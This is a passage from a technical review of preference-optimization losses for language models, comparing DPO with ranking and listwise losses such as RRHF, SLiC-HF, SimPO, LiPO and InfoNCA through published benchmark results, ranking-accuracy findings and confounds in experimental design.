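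On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, FTW learned about as well as GRPO and PPO when it kept the best one or two of every five attempts. When it kept three, the success rate peaked at around 40 percent and then collapsed. Each attempt either succeeded or failed, so whenever fewer than three of the five succeeded, FTW trained the policy to imitate failures, which made later successes rarer. On Search-R1, a test of answering questions with a search tool, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with FTW reached 35.5 percent accuracy. The results for GRPO (33.6 percent) and PPO (32.5 percent) came from an earlier paper, and de Vries and colleagues claim only to have matched them.

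## How the ranking losses compare with pairwise DPO

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing a loss they proposed themselves. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) also introduced a new method in *SimPO*, but they used RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO as baselines and had no stake in which of those three performed best.

### RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO under the same conditions

The tests used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in two versions. For the Base version, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on public chat data, then trained it on pairs of UltraFeedback responses written by other models. For the Instruct version, they started from a released chat model, sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and trained on the best and worst according to PairRM, the reward model from LLM-Blender.

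Every method therefore used one pair per prompt. That suits DPO and SLiC-HF, but RRHF normally ranks a longer list of responses, so the test evaluates only its loss, not its full procedure.

Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately, trying four learning rates for each. They also tried three values of β for DPO, four weights of the fine-tuning term for RRHF, and four weights and four margins for SLiC-HF. If they tested every combination, DPO had 12 settings, RRHF 16 and SLiC-HF 64, so extra tuning does not explain DPO's better results.

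The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical problems. GPT-4 Turbo judged both. For the last row, ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, labeled the responses.

| Starting model | Before training | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 8.4, 1.3 | 11.6, 6.9 | 10.9, 7.3 | 15.1, 10.4 | 21.5, 16.6 |
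| Mistral Instruct | 17.1, 12.6 | 25.3, 18.1 | 24.1, 18.9 | 26.8, 16.3 | 32.1, 21.0 |
| Llama 3 Base | 6.2, 3.3 | 10.8, 6.6 | 12.1, 10.3 | 18.2, 15.9 | 22.0, 23.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 26.0, 22.3 | 31.3, 26.5 | 26.9, 26.2 | 40.3, 32.6 | 44.7, 33.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 26.0, 22.3 | 37.9, 28.8 | 33.9, 29.3 | 48.2, 35.2 | 53.7, 36.5 |

The paper gives two versions of some RRHF and SLiC-HF scores, apparently because rows were swapped. The values above come from its more detailed results. In both versions, DPO leads by more than 5 points on Llama 3 Base.

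DPO clearly beat both ranking losses on three of the four starting models. On the fourth, Mistral Instruct, the three methods were practically tied, with win rates of 24.8, 24.6 and 24.9 percent without length control and overlapping confidence intervals on Arena-Hard.

DPO scored better on chat but lost accuracy in mathematics. On GSM8K, Llama 3 Instruct solved 68.7 percent of problems before training, 66.1 percent after RRHF, 66.6 percent after SLiC-HF and only 49.8 percent after DPO. For the other three models, SLiC-HF stayed within about a point of the starting score or improved on it. RRHF was less reliable, and on Mistral Base its score fell from 28.1 to 4.8 percent.

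Meng and colleagues suspect that a fine-tuning term protects mathematical ability. In support of this, adding such a term to SimPO, their own method, raised its GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 percent with the ArmoRM labels. Part of the difference between DPO and SLiC-HF may therefore come from SLiC-HF's fine-tuning term rather than its hinge loss.

### What held RRHF back

SimPO uses the same length-normalized score as RRHF but puts it in a logistic loss with a margin γ:

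$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Even with γ = 0, SimPO won 16.8 percent of comparisons on Mistral Base and 30.9 percent on Mistral Instruct, more than RRHF and DPO in both cases. The way RRHF scores responses is therefore probably not why it won less often.

One likely cause is that RRHF's hinge loss has no margin. In the four-response example, A leads D by 0.4 in length-normalized score, so RRHF's ranking loss for that pair is zero. With β = 2, SimPO's loss for the same pair is 0.37 without a margin and 0.80 with γ = 1, so training continues to widen the lead.

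The fine-tuning term is another possible cause, because the formula Meng and colleagues give for RRHF sums it over tokens. Even at a weight of 0.1, the smallest they tried, fine-tuning would push each token of a 300-token response 30 times as hard as ranking does. If their code follows the formula, their RRHF mostly trained the model to imitate the preferred response.

Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's success to the match between its score and the likelihoods that guide generation. That can't be the whole explanation, because RRHF's score matches those likelihoods equally well.

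### Why a softmax loss did badly in LiPO

The comparisons of listwise losses conflict more directly. Liu and colleagues found in LiPO that a softmax loss had a TL;DR win rate of 75.4 percent according to the ranking model, far below the 88.5 percent for DPO on all pairs. Chen and colleagues, who proposed NCA, found that their softmax loss, InfoNCA, did slightly better than DPO.

A possible reason, mentioned earlier, is that LiPO's softmax normalizes the labels directly, while InfoNCA takes exponentials first. In the four-response example, the targets are:

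| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiPO's softmax | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| InfoNCA, temperature 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Policy's current prediction | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

InfoNCA raises A's score with a weight of 0.40, compared with 0.19 for LiPO's softmax loss. LiPO's targets are met when A's implicit reward leads B's by 0.41, and InfoNCA's when the lead is 1.2. DPO has no such limit and keeps widening the lead.

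The contrast was probably greater in the experiments. In LiPO, even a response certain to beat the other seven would have a target only about 0.63 higher than an average response's, while InfoNCA's low default temperature usually gave nearly all the target probability to the best response.

This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tested it. A direct test would be to train on LiPO's lists with exponential labels at several temperatures. The closest evidence is the earlier result that reward-aware preference optimization, using a softmax loss with exponential labels, roughly matched DPO.

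The conflicting results also differ in size. InfoNCA led all-pairs DPO by a quarter of a point on MT-Bench and about two points on AlpacaEval, while LiPO's softmax trailed by 8.5 points on TL;DR even with PaLM 2-L as the judge. A reader can therefore accept that LiPO's version is a poor loss without believing that InfoNCA is better than DPO.

### Does DPO benefit from all pairs?

Chen and colleagues also found that training DPO on all six pairs from four responses brought no clear gain over one pair. LiPO and GroupDPO, by contrast, both reported gains from using many pairs. The studies had little in common apart from the logistic loss:

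| | NCA paper | LiPO | GroupDPO, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Mistral, 7B | T5, 770M | Gemma, 4B; OLMo, 7B and 32B |
| Responses per prompt | 4 | 8 | 16, or 8 for the 32B model |
| Who wrote them | various other models | the SFT model | 16 public models |
| Who judged them | GPT-4 | 11B ranking model | 8B reward model |
| Pairs used | all | all | only positive with negative |
| Single-pair baseline | best with a random other | one sampled pair | random positive with random negative |
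| Length-normalized rewards | no | no | yes |
| Added fine-tuning term | no | no | yes |
| Main evaluation | GPT-4 grades | ranking model and PaLM 2-L | mathematics, reasoning, coding, instructions |

The choice of pairs could explain part of the conflict. Half of the six pairs in the NCA paper exclude the best response, and sometimes GPT-4 rated the two responses in such a pair almost equally. Leng and colleagues compared only good responses with bad ones. They also discarded prompts where the two groups' rewards overlapped, which removed many of the hardest comparisons.

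The comparison also depends on how the DPO baseline selects its pair. The NCA paper pairs the best response with a random other one, which already gives DPO an informative pair. GroupDPO's main baseline picks both responses at random. When DPO used the best and worst responses instead, most of the group losses' advantage at 32B disappeared.

But the NCA result may be too imprecise to conflict with the others. The two versions of DPO differed by only 0.04 points on MT-Bench, and Meng and colleagues found that this benchmark, which has only 80 questions, hardly separates methods. In their tests on Llama 3 Instruct, GPT-4 gave SLiC-HF 8.1 and DPO 8.0 on MT-Bench, although the two methods' win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 26.9 and 40.3 percent. Using all pairs could therefore raise the win rate by several points without a noticeable change on MT-Bench.

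GroupDPO's results are also mixed, since all-pairs training helped the two larger models but not the smallest. The evidence favors using more pairs when the responses clearly differ in quality, but it doesn't show that more pairs always help.

### Do preference-tuned models rank well?

All these losses train on comparisons. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024; a different group from the one that proposed NCA) tested whether the resulting models give better responses higher likelihood. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much likelihood as the rejected one.

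The number of pairs ranked correctly depends heavily on the score used. In the four-response example, raw log-likelihood orders one of the six pairs correctly, implicit reward orders four, and length-normalized likelihood orders five. DPO optimizes the implicit reward, but the policy generates text from its own likelihoods, so Chen and colleagues consider the likelihoods more important in practice.

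The tests covered four public models with 7 billion parameters: Llama 2 Chat, Gemma IT, and the DPO versions of Zephyr and Tulu 2. On the validation data of AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset, accuracy was 53 to 54 percent with length normalization and 40 to 42 percent without it. Accuracy without normalization is below chance partly because people tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower likelihoods.

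A perfectly trained policy should do much better. If a share a of people prefer y_w to y_l, the optimum of the RLHF or DPO objective satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate the accuracy each model could have reached. Taking the median over different values of β, they found that actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points lower. These gaps may be overstated, because the calculation assumes that a unanimous vote means almost everyone would agree, which is weakly supported when only a few people rated the pair.

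Even the ideal policy doesn't always rank responses correctly. In the opening four-response example, with β = 0.1, it would rank A above D only if more than 99.3 percent of people preferred A.

The reference model also makes wrong rankings hard to correct during training. Let c be the rejected response's lead in reference log-likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss is at most

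$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

For A over D, c is 50, so the loss would have to fall to 0.007 for A to become as probable as D. DPO has already reduced the loss by more than half, from 0.693 to 0.313, but D is still far more probable than A.

They then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH data. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected less than 10 percent of the initially wrong rankings by the time validation loss was lowest. It mostly increased the margin on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

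Meng and colleagues found something similar with Mistral on UltraFeedback. Among the training pairs in which the preferred response had the higher implicit reward after DPO, the rejected response had the higher length-normalized likelihood in almost half. This independently supports the main finding, although it comes from the same year and a model of similar size.

DPO can improve a model's writing even if the model's ranking accuracy is low. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate on 500 prompts while training the Pythia model. Both rose at first, when the policy was close to the reference model. Later, accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept improving, but the win rate fell. They suggest that pushing preferred and rejected responses further apart eventually damages the general abilities the model learned in pretraining.

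Increasing SimPO's margin, γ, had a comparable effect. As Meng and colleagues raised it, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. RRHF's results on mathematics were an extreme case, in which the model ranked solutions much better but solved far fewer problems. Ranking accuracy is therefore useful for studying what a loss does, but it is a poor criterion for choosing a loss.

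### What changes along with the loss

Much of the apparent advantage of a new loss can come from other parts of the experiment, such as the labeler. Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM while keeping the same starting model, Llama 3 Instruct. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.9 points with DPO, 7.0 with SLiC-HF and 6.6 with RRHF. With the original labels, DPO led RRHF by 9.0 points, so changing the labeler helped nearly as much as switching from RRHF to DPO.

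The source of the responses can matter even more. In the RSO experiments on dialogue, most of the gain over DPO trained on human-labeled pairs came with the switch to responses sampled from the SFT model. A paper that introduces a loss together with fresh samples also has to test DPO on those samples.

Longer answers can change which of two methods scores higher. Meng and colleagues also tested CPO, which resembles SLiC-HF but uses a logistic loss. With Mistral Instruct on Arena-Hard, which does not penalize length, CPO scored 22.6 percent and DPO 16.3 percent, but CPO's answers were 57 percent longer than DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2 with length control, CPO scored 23.8 percent and DPO 26.8 percent.

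Tuning is harder to equalize because the same setting can have different effects in different losses. LiPO used β = 0.05 for every loss, but β affects a softmax loss with fixed target leads differently than it affects DPO, because with a smaller β the policy must change more to reach the same lead. Meng and colleagues also found that the learning rate strongly affected the results and that its best value varied by method.

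Evaluation can favor whichever loss fits the labeler most closely. In both LiPO and the NCA paper, the model that labeled the training responses also helped judge the final responses. Meng and colleagues' Base tests have a milder version of this problem, because GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback responses and GPT-4 Turbo judged the final responses.

GroupDPO relies mostly on benchmarks with checkable answers, but its checkpoint selection raises another concern. Leng and colleagues tested the models on mathematics throughout offline training, then reported the better result from two checkpoints, the one that scored best on those tests and the last one. If the final results use the same tests, the reported scores are too high, especially for methods whose results fluctuate a lot during training.

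### A fair test at equal compute

A test of the loss alone should use the same starting model, prompts, responses and labels for every method. It should add the fine-tuning term to all the losses or to none, give each method the same number of tuning runs, and repeat the final runs with different random seeds. It should choose checkpoints on separate prompts and score the answers with a judge not used for labeling, correcting for length. LiPO comes closest to this standard on training data, because it trained with all seven losses on the same lists.

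A fair test of whether groups are better than pairs must also give both methods equal computation. One control would split a group of 16 responses into eight separate pairs, so that DPO also processes each response once. If the group loss still performs better, it makes better use of the same responses.

Another control would give DPO eight times as many prompts, each with one pair. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more responses per prompt and more prompts. The budget should include the cost of generating and judging the responses, which is easy to overlook when the dataset already exists.

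Comparisons with DPO should count the computation that losses without a reference model save. In Meng and colleagues' test, SimPO took about 20 percent less time and 10 percent less memory per GPU than a standard DPO implementation. In the same running time, it could therefore train for about a quarter more steps. Developers can avoid DPO's extra memory use by computing and storing the reference model's log-likelihoods before training.

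### What developers use

TRL's DPO trainer offers a pairwise form of NCA as well as the hinge on implicit rewards. The NCA option takes one preferred and one rejected response, so it doesn't use longer lists or numerical rewards.

Among large released models, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B used a loss based on reward values. More often, developers have kept DPO's pairwise comparison and added parts that also appear in RRHF. Leng and colleagues cite Tulu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025), two openly documented model families, for length normalization, and Meta's Llama 3 for a fine-tuning term on the preferred response. With both additions, the loss for a pair is

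$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

Leng and colleagues used this form for their DPO baseline, with λ = 1. Because the rewards are averages per token, β has to be much larger than in ordinary DPO, and they used values from 2 to 15. For the pair A over D in the four-response example, with β = 5, the preference term is 0.05 and the fine-tuning term is 1.10. A already leads D by a wide margin, so the fine-tuning term raises A's likelihood about four times as strongly as the preference term.
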